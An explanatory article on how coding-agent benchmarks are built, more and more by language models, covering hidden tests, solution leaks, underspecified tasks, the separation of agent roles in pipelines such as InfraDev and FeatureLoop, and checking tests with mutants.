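# Coding-agent evaluations written by language models: task descriptions, tests, filtering, human spot checks and leaked solutions

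## What is a coding-agent evaluation, and why have language models write it?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. A coding-agent evaluation is a set of programming tasks with an automatic grader. For each task, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a written request, often a bug report. It edits the code, and the grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The agent's resolved rate is the share of tasks on which its code passes all the required tests. Companies publish resolved rates when they release a model. OpenAI also uses such results to inform its deployment and safety decisions, according to its July 2026 paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

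People wrote the first tasks of this kind, mostly as a by-product of reporting and fixing bugs in public. Researchers later turned those reports and fixes into evaluations. Language models have since taken over more and more of the writing, and in some projects they write both the request and the tests.

### The parts of a task

Most of these evaluations draw on GitHub, a site where programmers store projects and discuss changes to them. Users report problems as "issues", and developers propose changes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers may merge. GitHub keeps every past version of the code, so anyone can retrieve the code as it was just before a given fix. The agent works on that repository snapshot.

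*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists what accompanies the code snapshot. The snapshot sits in a container, a packaged environment with the right language version and libraries, so that the code runs the same way on any machine. The task description is the text the agent reads. The reference solution is a known working answer, usually the developers' own patch (a file recording which lines to remove and which to add). The hidden tests generally come from the same pull request as the patch. The grader adds them to the agent's code, runs them and checks the output against two lists of tests that have to pass.

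To see what the two lists are for, suppose a calendar library has a function, `parse_duration`, that converts text into seconds. It correctly returns 7200 for "2h", but it returns 3600 for "1h30m" because it reads only the first number and unit. A user files an issue saying that durations with more than one unit come out wrong. A maintainer rewrites the function to add up every number-and-unit pair, and in the same pull request adds a test that "1h30m" gives 5400.

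That new test fails on the old code and passes once the maintainer's patch is applied, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The library already had a test that "2h" gives 7200. That test passes before and after the patch, so it is a pass-to-pass test, and it catches a fix that breaks something else. An agent resolves the task only if its code passes both tests.

### Four ways to get it wrong

If the task description in this example also said "the function calls `re.match`, which stops after the first pair; use `re.findall` and sum the results," the agent would no longer have to find the cause or think of a remedy. That line would be a solution leak, which is any way the agent can get all or part of the answer without working it out. A copy of the corrected file left in the container would count too.

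Or suppose the maintainer also decided, while rewriting the function, that an unknown unit such as "5x" should raise an error instead of returning zero, and added a test for that. The user wrote nothing about unknown units, so an agent that fixes exactly what the user reported will fail, and the task is underspecified. Deciding whether a task is underspecified takes some judgement. If every other function in the library raised the same error on bad input, a careful programmer could infer the requirement, and the omission would be fair.

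An overly strict test rejects correct code over a detail. For example, the maintainer might put the new loop in a helper function called `_split_pairs`, and the hidden test might import that helper by name. An agent that writes the loop directly inside `parse_duration` then fails because the import crashes, even though its code parses every duration correctly.

The opposite fault is a weak test. The maintainer tested only "1h30m", so a patch that handles only hours followed by minutes passes, even though it still gets "1d6h" wrong.

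Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the description passes the tests and every other solution fails. Underspecified tasks and overly strict tests violate the first condition, and weak tests violate the second. Nobody can try every possible solution, so the definition is an ideal. The usual minimum check is only that the reference solution passes and the untouched code fails. All four faulty versions of the `parse_duration` task would pass this check.

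Taken literally, the definition also allows solution leaks. If the description gives away the fix, correct code still passes and wrong code still fails, so the grade is accurate but measures very little. Dan and colleagues still count leaks as defects. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for leaks better with a broader framework that separates outcome validity (a pass means that the agent did the task) from task validity (an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability under test). A leak breaks task validity because an agent without the ability can succeed.

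### How people built the early benchmarks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the format in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only candidates with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. They built the environments by hand, one for each release version of each project. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

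Jimenez and colleagues anticipated some of the faults. They left out comments posted after work on the fix had begun, since those could contain the solution, and they excluded tasks whose tests call functions that the fix itself introduced, since nobody could guess the names. But the issues and tests were still awkward material for an evaluation. People file issues for maintainers who know the project and can ask questions, and maintainers write tests to check their own fix, so the tests need not accept anyone else's.

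OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of an underspecified task with an overly strict test, taken from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had noticed that one function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the code to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on later, in a discussion the agent could not see.

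OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, rating the severity of problems with its description and tests from 0 to 3, and the most severe rating counted. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified description and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Overall, the procedure removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that letting one of three reviewers rule out a task is probably overzealous. It built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's score with the best publicly available agent setup rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. Some of that gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if broken tasks had been lowering them.

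Even so, some flawed tasks remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found that at least 59.4% were flawed. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because models are more likely to fail flawed tasks. But it means that at least about 82 tasks, or one in six of the full benchmark, were flawed even though three reviewers had passed each one. In one task, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out this kind of fault in 2023, but it got past both the filter and the reviewers.

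Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to repair descriptions as well as discard bad ones. Their set has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. People rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements, written with the hidden tests in view. They also listed any class or function names the tests depended on, under the heading "interface". In the calendar example, the requirements would include the error for unknown units, and the interface would include `_split_pairs`. These additions would make both tasks fair without changing the tests, but they would also make the descriptions longer and more likely to give the solution away.

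It also took a great deal of work, because engineers built the containers by hand and people checked every fail-to-pass test for relevance. Even so, OpenAI estimated in its July 2026 audit that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The repaired edition by Dan and colleagues took 23 engineers 404 hours, and the best agent resolves 99.4% of its tasks.

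### Why developers automate

Benchmarks become less useful over time. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Public tasks also end up in the training data of new models, so a good score may reflect memory. Both problems call for a steady supply of new tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-at-Scale* that real issues can't provide it, because they appear only as fast as people report and fix bugs, and turning them into tasks by hand is expensive.

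Training requires many more tasks than evaluation does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. Training tasks have the same parts as evaluation tasks and can have the same faults, but a wrong grade during training also teaches the model something wrong. The largest automatically built collections of tasks are mainly for training, though their methods can also be used for evaluations.

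In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built tasks without human involvement. A language model read each project's installation files and wrote setup instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. This produced 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. Instead of using human reviewers, they trained a model on the SWE-bench Verified reviews to predict what a reviewer would decide. It agreed with the human label 79% of the time on whether a description was clear and 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair. Always giving the most common answer on clarity would have scored about 80%, because 329 of the 413 descriptions used to check the model fell in the same category. The predictions were released as task labels that users can filter by.

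The successor is Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, with 32,079 issue-linked tasks in 20 programming languages. No person checked the tasks one by one. The pipeline started from nearly 30 million pull requests and narrowed them in stages:

| What remained after each stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
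| With tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| In repositories with enough activity | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Environment works, at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Description judged clear by three models | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same test results in three repeated runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

In SWE-rebench V2, only 7% of the pull requests that reached the setup stage became working tasks. Paying engineers to do the setup would be too expensive at that rate, but an agent tried each of the 21,692 repositories once, at about nine cents a try, for roughly $1,900 in model calls. Building and testing the containers took another 26,400 hours of machine time. SWE-bench Verified needed 5,097 human reviews to produce 500 tasks. At that ratio, a set the size of SWE-rebench V2 would need more than 300,000 reviews.

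SWE-rebench V2's tasks get less scrutiny than those OpenAI's reviewers checked. The three judging models removed a fifth of the working tasks for unclear descriptions, while OpenAI's reviewers flagged 38.3%, but the two pools differ, so the gap alone proves little. The handling of tests is stronger evidence. OpenAI's reviewers flagged tests far more often than descriptions, yet SWE-rebench V2 has no stage that removes a task because its tests are unfair. Instead, a model labels tasks with suspected problems, such as a test that requires a name the description doesn't give, and users decide which tasks to leave out. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect tasks remain.

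*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a larger set, with 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 repositories. Some of these also had ambiguous descriptions, or tests that did not match the descriptions.

### Which jobs models now do

Setting up the environment was the first job language models took over, and it is the least controversial, since running the project's own tests shows fairly quickly whether the setup works. In SWE-rebench V2, a model also writes the programs that turn raw test output into a list of passes and failures. The SWE-Universe agent writes the whole grading script, which usually runs the developers' tests. Where those have no simple way to start, the agent writes a new test.

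Language models were next used to write task descriptions, because most pull requests have no linked issue that could serve as one. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model write descriptions for these pull requests from the developer's notes and the patch, which gave them more than 120,000 further tasks. The SWE-at-Scale pipeline creates new bugs instead of relying on existing ones. Trained on 13,407 real fixes in reverse, one model adds bugs to working code. The project's existing tests show whether anything broke, and another model writes an issue as though a user had run into the problem.

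In other projects, models write both the task description and the tests. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write the description and another to add hidden tests, because 24 of the 36 selected pull requests came with no test of a numerical result. The developers' patch is still available to check the new tests against. The pipeline in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) produces command-line tasks for training. A model writes the description and the tests, under instructions not to reveal the method. The tasks have no reference solution, on the grounds that producing a correct one is too difficult without human verification, so a wrong test can't be caught by running a known correct solution against it.

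## How do the pipelines divide the work between agents?

If one agent writes the description, the hidden tests and the reference solution, the three will usually agree with one another even when the agent has misunderstood the feature, because it will repeat the misunderstanding in each. An agent that has seen the solution may also reveal part of it in the description. Most pipelines therefore split the writing among several agents and restrict what each can read. Such a restriction is an information boundary if permissions or separate workspaces enforce it, so that an agent can't open the files it isn't meant to see. Some pipelines have no information boundary and only instruct the model, in its prompt, not to reveal the solution.

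How finely a developer can split the work depends on what already exists when the agents begin.

### What the agents start from

A merged pull request provides the most material: a working solution, at least a few tests and some explanation from the developer. For InfraDev, Deng and colleagues started from 21,389 pull requests merged between January 2025 and September 2026 into three open-source projects: Megatron-LM (for training large language models), vLLM (for running them) and verl (for reinforcement learning). They kept the pull requests that changed at least 1,000 lines and added tests, then hand-picked 36 that concerned each project's core functions. The average task requires changes to about 17 files.

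But the solution to every such task has been public since the merge. Feature requests that nobody has fulfilled yet avoid this problem. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) uses them for FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks from 34 projects. Each task begins with at least two related public issues. One task combines five requests to the developers of Excalidraw, a drawing program, including faster creation of connected shapes, a blur effect and the use of one shape as a mask for others. The issues supply a goal but no tests or solution, so the agents have to write both.

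SWE-at-Scale inserts bugs into working code, so the original code serves as the reference solution and only the description is left to write. Chen and colleagues allowed five attempts per file, and their better model produced a usable bug for 94% of the starting points. The model that writes the description receives the code change that introduced the bug, the source of a failing test, the output of that test and two sample issues, so it could leak the solution or details of the test. Any gaps in the project's tests also carry over, because a realistic bug that no existing test catches never becomes a task.

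In the better variant of SWE-at-Scale, one model describes a bug as plain editing instructions, and a second model carries them out without being told that the result will be broken. Chen and colleagues wanted the bugs to follow patterns learned from real fixes, and a model told that it was writing a bug might produce its own typical mistakes instead.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) mixes these sources in its 80 coding tasks. Thirty-four are based on real commits, 24 are clean-room reimplementations (new code that reproduces what an existing program does), and 22 use entirely synthetic projects. The requests are short and colloquial, as if from a colleague, and deliberately leave out file names, interfaces and edge cases, which the agent is supposed to recover from the code. This can be fair if the tests accept any reasonable way of filling the gaps, but it would not work for InfraDev,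 whose tests call particular functions by name.

### InfraDev: tests first, then a description to match

Deng and colleagues begin with the tests because the developers' own tests, which they call the official tests, are too permissive. Of the 15 selected pull requests meant to save time, memory or communication, 13 have no test of the saving, so an agent could skip the optimisation and still pass. But adding such a test can leave the task underspecified, because the description may not mention the saving. The pipeline therefore writes new tests and a new description together, with one agent for each.

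One of the verl tasks, for example, involves a pull request for reinforcement learning, where one program (the trainer) keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A second program, the rollout engine, uses a copy of the model to produce new attempts, and that copy needs refreshing after every training step. The pull request makes the refresh more efficient by sending only the weights that have changed.

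The test writer first summarises what the pull request is meant to do, in this case send only the weights that have changed. It then writes adversarial patches, deliberately wrong solutions that still pass every official test. One of them sends all 65,536 entries when only 655 have changed. The rollout engine should end up with the right weights either way, so a test that only compares weights would pass both versions. The agent therefore adds a hidden test that counts the entries sent.

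A script then checks the new tests and the adversarial patches against each other. Every new test must pass on the developers' patch three times in a row. It must also fail on the old code, on every adversarial patch and on a "hollow" patch, where all the new functions exist but raise an error when called. The hollow patch exposes tests that only check whether a function exists. The adversarial patches must do at least as well on the official tests as the developers' patch does. If any of these conditions fails, the agent revises its tests or patches and the script runs again. If the conditions still aren't met after the allotted rounds, the pull request gets no new tests.

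The script can't confirm that an adversarial patch is wrong. The agent records which promise each patch breaks, but the procedure never checks that record by running anything. If the agent mistook an unusual but correct solution for a wrong one, the procedure would demand tests that reject it, and those tests would be too strict. There is little doubt that a patch is wrong if it sends 65,536 entries instead of 655. But a patch might send 700 entries because it groups the changed weights into small blocks. Whether that breaks the promise depends on how one interprets the pull request, and the agent that wrote the patch makes that judgment.

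The test writer then passes on a record of the behaviours the tests check and the names they use, with the types of input each one takes, but not the test code. A separate program reads the code and lists every name that the developers' patch introduces and at least one test refers to. Deng and colleagues call this list the interface contract.

The description writer works from the record, the interface contract, the original pull-request text, the official tests and the developers' patch. It must either state each behaviour as a requirement or explicitly leave it to the evaluated agent to decide. It may say what the change has to do but not how, so it can't give algorithms, formulas or numerical constants. It also leaves out any detail that could count as either "what" or "how". For example, the description of the verl task can say that the code should send only changed weights, but not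 how to find or pack them.

A linter, a simple program that scans text for fixed patterns, then rejects the description if any name from the interface contract is missing. A checker agent rejects the description if it reveals part of the solution. The description writer revises it until it passes both checks.

The description writer never sees the new tests, so it can't copy from them, but it has read the entire solution. Only its instructions and the checker agent's judgement keep the solution out of the description. A program ensures that the description includes every required name, but there is no comparable guarantee for required behaviours. The standard template even includes a notice that the exact numerical behaviour checked by the tests is withheld. That is harmless as long as any correct calculation gives the right number, but if the developer made an arbitrary choice that affects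 the result, nobody can pass the test by reasoning alone.

### What the new tests and descriptions changed

Six models attempted all 36 tasks, which gave 216 submissions. The official tests accepted 102 of them, and the new tests rejected 33 of those, or 32%. The rejections are spread very unevenly over the three projects:

| Project | Tasks | Submissions | Pass the official tests | Also pass the new tests |
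|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 19 | 114 | 58 | 45 |
| vLLM | 10 | 60 | 9 | 6 |
| verl | 7 | 42 | 35 | 18 |
| All | 36 | 216 | 102 | 69 |

About half of the rejected submissions come from the seven verl tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol passes the official tests on all seven, but only three of its solutions pass the new tests. On vLLM, almost no submissions pass the official tests, so the new ones make little difference.

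The 32% measures how often two sets of tests disagree. It doesn't show that the official tests are weak unless the new ones are right. There is some evidence that they are. For five of the six models, Deng and colleagues grouped the failing tests and compared the failed checks with the description and the submitted code. For example, they found 35 submissions that mishandled data that has to persist between calls, such as a cache or a counter. Only the new tests caught the error in 15 of those. But Deng and colleagues also built the benchmark, so an outside review of the 33 rejections would be useful.

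The new descriptions made an even bigger difference. Deng and colleagues gave two models, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the original pull-request text instead of the new descriptions on the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. Neither model resolved any of the tasks, whereas with the new descriptions they resolved ten and eight, respectively. The abstract's claim that "no model resolves a single task" is broader than the experiment, which left out the other four models and the other two projects.

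A score of zero is not very surprising either, because the original texts leave out names that the tests call. So the experiment is good evidence that tests and descriptions have to match, but it doesn't show whether the new descriptions give too much away. Deng and colleagues argue that they don't, because the best model still resolves only 52.6% of these tasks. But a description could reveal half of a solution and the other half could still be too hard for most agents.

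### FeatureLoop: separate authors, one specification

Each FeatureLoop task has two to eight stages. The evaluated agent receives an opening request and then further requests as it works, so the task description is a series of messages. Everything the agent built earlier has to keep working.

Several agents first select the issues, decide what the finished feature should do, put the requirements in order and build the environment. Another agent turns the result into a specification, which Feng and colleagues call the contract. For each requirement, it records what the user does, what should and should not happen, which earlier behaviour must be preserved, how much freedom the programmer has and how to check the outcome. A reviewing agent compares the specification with the original issues. The specification is then frozen. Any substantive change creates a new version, and the pipeline must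 repeat all the later steps that depend on it.

Three agents then work from the frozen specification. The first writes the messages to the evaluated agent, the second writes the hidden tests, and the third writes a reference solution for every stage. Before the third agent starts, the pipeline runs the hidden tests on later public versions of the project and drops any candidate whose whole feature already appears there.

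The rules on access are as follows:

| Role | May read | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that select issues and plan the feature | Public issues, starting code, other evidence from the project | No tests, no reference solution, no solutions by evaluated agents |
| Specification author | The issues, the feature plan, the order of requirements, a report on the environment | The same |
| Description writer | The specification and the story of how a user would come to each request | No hidden tests, no reference solution |
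| Test writer and its critic | The specification, starting code, environment, plan of the stages, their own test files | No reference code and no results from running it |
| Reference author and its critic | The specification, starting code, environment, plan of the stages, their own workspace | No tests, test data, expected values or test results |
| Adjudicator, who settles failures | The specification, results of runs, summaries of the tests and of changed files | No write access to both sides, no unrecorded passing of code between them |
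| Human reviewer | Sources, specification, messages, tests, reference solution, records of runs | No edits outside the revision procedure |

The test writer and the reference author each have their own view of the repository and their own tool permissions, which keep their files and conversation histories separate. By default, they also run on models from different families, such as one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek.

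Their work is compared only when a program runs the tests on the reference solution. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's code, then pass on the current stage's code and on every later one. If they don't, someone has to find the cause. A faulty test requires changes only to the tests, while a faulty reference solution requires rebuilding that stage and the ones after it. If the two authors have read an ambiguous sentence in the specification differently, the specification needs a new version.

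This arrangement prevents some of the faults from the calendar example. A test writer who hasn't seen the reference solution can't write a test that imports its helper function `_split_pairs` or copies a wrong answer from it. Suppose the reference code turns "90s" into 60 because it drops incomplete minutes. A test writer who ran that code to find the expected value would write 60 into the test, and the code would pass. A test writer who had only the specification would expect 90, so the test would fail and reveal the mistake. Similarly, a reference author who can't see the tests can't write code that handles only the tested cases.

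The description writer also never reads the code, so it can't reveal it, and the pipeline depends less than InfraDev does on someone spotting a leak afterwards. The writer could still repeat too much of the specification, so a reviewer checks each message for wording from the tests and for requirements that belong to a later stage.

### Mistakes that separate authors share

None of this helps when the specification is wrong. Suppose it said that a value with an unknown unit, such as "5x", counts as zero, although every other function in the library raises an error on bad input. The test writer would test for zero, the reference solution would return zero, and the tests would pass. An evaluated agent that followed the library's convention would then fail. An ambiguous specification can cause the same problem. If it doesn't say whether "1h1h" is valid, both authors have to guess, and they may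 well guess alike.

Using different model families makes identical guesses less likely, but probably by less than one would hope. Software engineers have studied a version of this question since the 1980s under the name N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote on each output. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities implement one specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar habits of reasoning.

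Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification, 23 models, five agent products and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. These shared failures occurred across agent products and programming languages, and Ron and colleagues traced many of them to passages of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

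The same experiment also gives a reason to use separate authors. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. More than two thirds of all possible trios never failed. These numbers don't transfer directly to FeatureLoop, which compares a program with a set of tests and sends disagreements back for repair. But it seems reasonable to expect the same pattern there, with a second author catching many of the first one's slips but few of the mistakes that the specification makes likely.

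Feng and colleagues rely on human reviewers for those, who read the specification against its sources and follow each task message by message. The team also had four models attempt 123 candidate tasks that already ran correctly, checked the attempts for signs that the task was at fault, and kept 61. Trial runs can reveal a flaw that the tests and the reference solution share, because the models see only the messages. If all four models miss a requirement in the same way, perhaps no message stated it. However, the pipeline draws its authors and critics from a pool that includes all four of these models, so a misreading that models in the pool tend to make could survive the trial runs too.

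### Pipelines with fewer boundaries

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) uses three agents, but the same one writes each task's description, hidden tests and reference solution. To test whether tidy code makes an agent's work easier, Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behave alike, but one is cleaner. The first agent maps the differences between the versions, and the second drafts outlines of tasks that would take an agent through the affected code. People select and edit the best outlines, and the third agent turns them into full tasks. The final set has 33 tasks.

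Since one agent writes all three parts, a misunderstanding can affect the whole task. To limit the damage, the description must mention only externally visible behaviour, with no file or function names, and the tests must use only the program's public interface. For example, one task requires labelling failed job launches with the stage at which they failed. The description doesn't specify the wording of the labels. It asks for exactly one label per failure and different labels for different stages, so a test can check the labels by comparing two failures.

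The paired repositories also make the usual check stricter, because the reference solution has to pass the tests in both versions. A test that depended on the internal layout of one version would probably fail in the other. If a task fails this check, or if the untouched code passes its tests, the agent gets two rounds to repair it before people rewrite or drop it. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 92% of the hidden tests on average when given only the description. It is therefore unlikely that many tests check for behavior the description leaves out, but this result is not evidence against weak tests or leaks.

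*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRDBench, in which the evaluated agent builds a whole Python project from a written list of requirements. To create each task, a coding agent writes the requirements and GPT-4.1 outlines the tests. An agent then drafts the project, to give the tests something to run on, and writes detailed test criteria to fit that draft. People run the tests, compare the expected results with the requirements and report faults, which the agent repairs. When no faults remain, the team deletes the draft, so the evaluated agent has to start from nothing. People spent about eight hours on each of the 50 projects.

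Fu and colleagues kept only tasks that had been through at least five rounds of repair, to guarantee quality and difficulty. The rule is odd because it would exclude a task that was sound after two rounds.

The larger risk is that the test criteria copy accidental features of the draft. In a project that locates a distribution centre for restaurants in Anhui province, China, one criterion runs the file `src/centroid.py`. An agent starting with an empty folder can meet this criterion only if it knows what to call the file. Another criterion in the same project is too loose. It checks that the computed centre lies between 115 and 120 degrees of longitude and between 30 and 35 degrees of latitude, an area of very roughly 470 by 560 kilometres. A program that ignored the restaurants and always returned the middle of that area would apparently pass.

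The terminal-task pipeline separates the work least. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the description, the tests and the input files in a single pass, and the only safeguard against leaks is a rule in its prompt. Some tasks start from an existing problem with a known solution. For these, the model is given the solution as a guide to the correct test results, so it has the solution available while it writes the description.

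In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3.2 also attempted the tasks, and 83,448 of its 264,207 recorded attempts, about 32%, passed the tests. Without reference solutions, nobody can tell how many of the other attempts failed because the model made a mistake and how many because the test was wrong or the task impossible. This uncertainty mattered little for training. The smallest model scored 12.4% on a separate benchmark after learning from all the attempts, but 5.1% after learning from only the successful ones, so the team used every attempt. Test results can't be ignored in an evaluation, because they determine the score.

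## How can tests written by a model be checked by running them?

A hidden test is a program, so the obvious way to check it is to run it on code already known to be correct or incorrect. A test that passes incorrect code or fails correct code is faulty. Getting this code is hard because a pipeline usually has only one working solution and a copy of the project without the change. Someone still has to write plausible incorrect solutions, along with correct ones that differ from the reference solution, and confirm which are correct.

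### What each check catches

The simplest check is to run the tests on the reference solution several times. This removes tests that require something the reference doesn't do, and most flaky tests, whose results change between runs, for example because they depend on the clock. It doesn't catch weak tests, because a test that checks nothing always passes. It also misses overly strict tests, because the reference solution has the exact details they require. If the reference has a bug, the check removes tests that require the correct result and keeps those that require the wrong one.

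Running the tests on code that doesn't do the job takes little extra effort. This code can be the project as it was before the change or, if the agent has to build a whole program, a dummy that does almost nothing. Tests of new behaviour should fail on it, and any that pass are worthless. Pass-to-pass tests are exempt. Weak tests can still meet this requirement. The "1h30m" test from the calendar example does, because the old `parse_duration` fails it, as would a dummy that always returns zero.

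Exposing a weak test like that requires code that is almost right. InfraDev's adversarial patches are one source of such code. Another is mutation, where a program or a model introduces one small fault into the reference solution. If every test passes on the altered copy, called a mutant, the tests have missed that fault. This check can expose weak tests that a dummy would not, but only for the kinds of fault introduced. It also favours strict tests. A test that compared every character of the output with the reference solution's would catch many mutants, but it would also reject many correct programs.

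To find overly strict tests, evaluation builders can run them on correct solutions written independently by people or models that have seen neither the tests nor the reference solution. If a correct solution fails, either a test is too strict or the task description leaves something out. If it passes, that is good evidence that the tests are not too strict and the description is complete, but no evidence that the tests would reject incorrect solutions. Independent correct solutions are also the hardest to obtain, because the usual way to check that a solution is correct is to run the tests. When one fails, a person or a model has to read the code, the test and the description to decide which is wrong.

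A solution leak passes all of these checks, because they run code and never look at what the evaluated agent was told.

### ProgramBench: recording what a program does

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the two checks that need the fewest resources, and on a very large number of tests. In each task, an agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must rebuild the program from scratch in any language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and the video converter FFmpeg. The hidden tests only run the agent's program and check its output, such as printed text, files or the exit code (a number that signals success or failure). They can't import a helper function by name, which rules out one common kind of overly strict test.

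Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, working as an agent with a budget of $3 per run. It read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, ran the program on varied inputs, and turned what it observed into assertions, the lines of a test that state what must be true. For example, one test for the compression tool zstd compresses random bytes and confirms that the tool's integrity check accepts the result. It then damages one byte and confirms that the check reports an error.

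While writing tests, the agent measured line coverage (the share of the program's source lines that run at least once during the tests) and added tests to reach the remaining lines. This produced a median of 750 tests per task, compared with an average of 28 from one request for a comprehensive set and 52 from six more specialised requests. About a fifth of the final tests come from the developers' own collections, and the agent wrote the rest. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

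A linter then searched the test code for weak assertions. It flagged tests that checked only whether the program exited without an error, accepted either of two outputs, or looked for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters. It also flagged tests that wrote the file they were supposed to compare the output with. The agent had to revise each flagged test and each test that failed on the original program. The pipeline then dropped any test that still failed on the original program, gave inconsistent results, or passed on a dummy program.

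A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critical post about the benchmark, found that one task had 79 tests, about a tenth of its total, marked as ignored because the original program had failed them. The check seems to have worked as intended, since ignored tests don't count towards the score, although the commenter considered this a serious defect.

The linter and the trial runs also cut the average share of a task's tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The pipeline then dropped the remaining tests that the program passed. Four leading models had pass rates 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the revised tests, but their ranking stayed the same. Unfair tests could also lower every model's score without changing the order, so Yang and colleagues seem too quick to take the unchanged ranking as confirmation that the assertions had become stricter in a useful way.

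Yang and colleagues also compare the generated tests with developers' own tests. Across 100 projects, the generated tests cover 79.7% of lines on average, and the developers' tests 56.8%. But many of those developers tested only individual functions, not the whole program. In 12 projects whose developers do test the whole program, the advantage disappears, with median coverage of 67% for the generated tests and 73% for the developers' tests. The generated tests cover more lines in six of these projects and at least ten percentage points fewer in four, including FFmpeg.

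### Why line coverage doesn't measure fault detection

Coverage records which lines ran, and a line can run without any test checking its result. Even with good assertions, a fault may affect only inputs that no test uses. Suppose the corrected `parse_duration` keeps a small table with the length of each unit in seconds, goes through the number-and-unit pairs in a loop and adds them up. The two tests from the calendar example, "2h" and "1h30m", run every line of it, so coverage is 100%. Here is how five mutants of the function do on the same tests:

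| Change to the function | "2h" (should be 7200) | "1h30m" (should be 5400) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first pair | 7200 | 3600 | Killed |
| Counts a minute as 6 seconds | 7200 | 3780 | Killed |
| Counts a day as 8,640 seconds | 7200 | 5400 | Survives |
| Stops after the second pair | 7200 | 5400 | Survives |
| Adds the pairs from right to left | 7200 | 5400 | Equivalent |

Tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The last mutant gives the right answer for every possible input, so no fair test could kill it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) excludes such equivalent mutants and defines the mutation score as the share of the remaining mutants that the tests kill. Here that is 2 of 4, or 50%. A third test, checking that "1d6h" gives 108,000, would kill the mutant with the wrong value for a day and raise the score to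 75%, while coverage would stay at 100%.

Something similar seems to have happened with cmatrix, a ProgramBench task in which the program fills the terminal with falling characters. The blog post *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) points out that most of the task's tests check command-line options, and the few that concern the animation check only that something happened. Starting the animation runs the code that draws it, so those lines count as covered, but a program with a poor animation could still score very well. When DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, attempted the task four times for the post, three of the attempts passed 99% of the tests.

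### How many faults do model-written tests catch?

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, measured this with mutants, which are altered versions of a program. For each of 165 ProgramBench programs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a detailed specification of everything the program's tests check. Coding agents then made an average of 74 mutants per program, about 12,000 in all, each of which breaks one requirement of the specification.

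Most of the mutants are deliberately hard to detect. The agents refined them to break as little other behavior as possible, until 73% failed exactly one of the existing tests. A typical program has 679 such tests. New tests can kill one of these mutants only if they check the specific requirement it breaks. A perfect score is possible because the existing tests kill every mutant.

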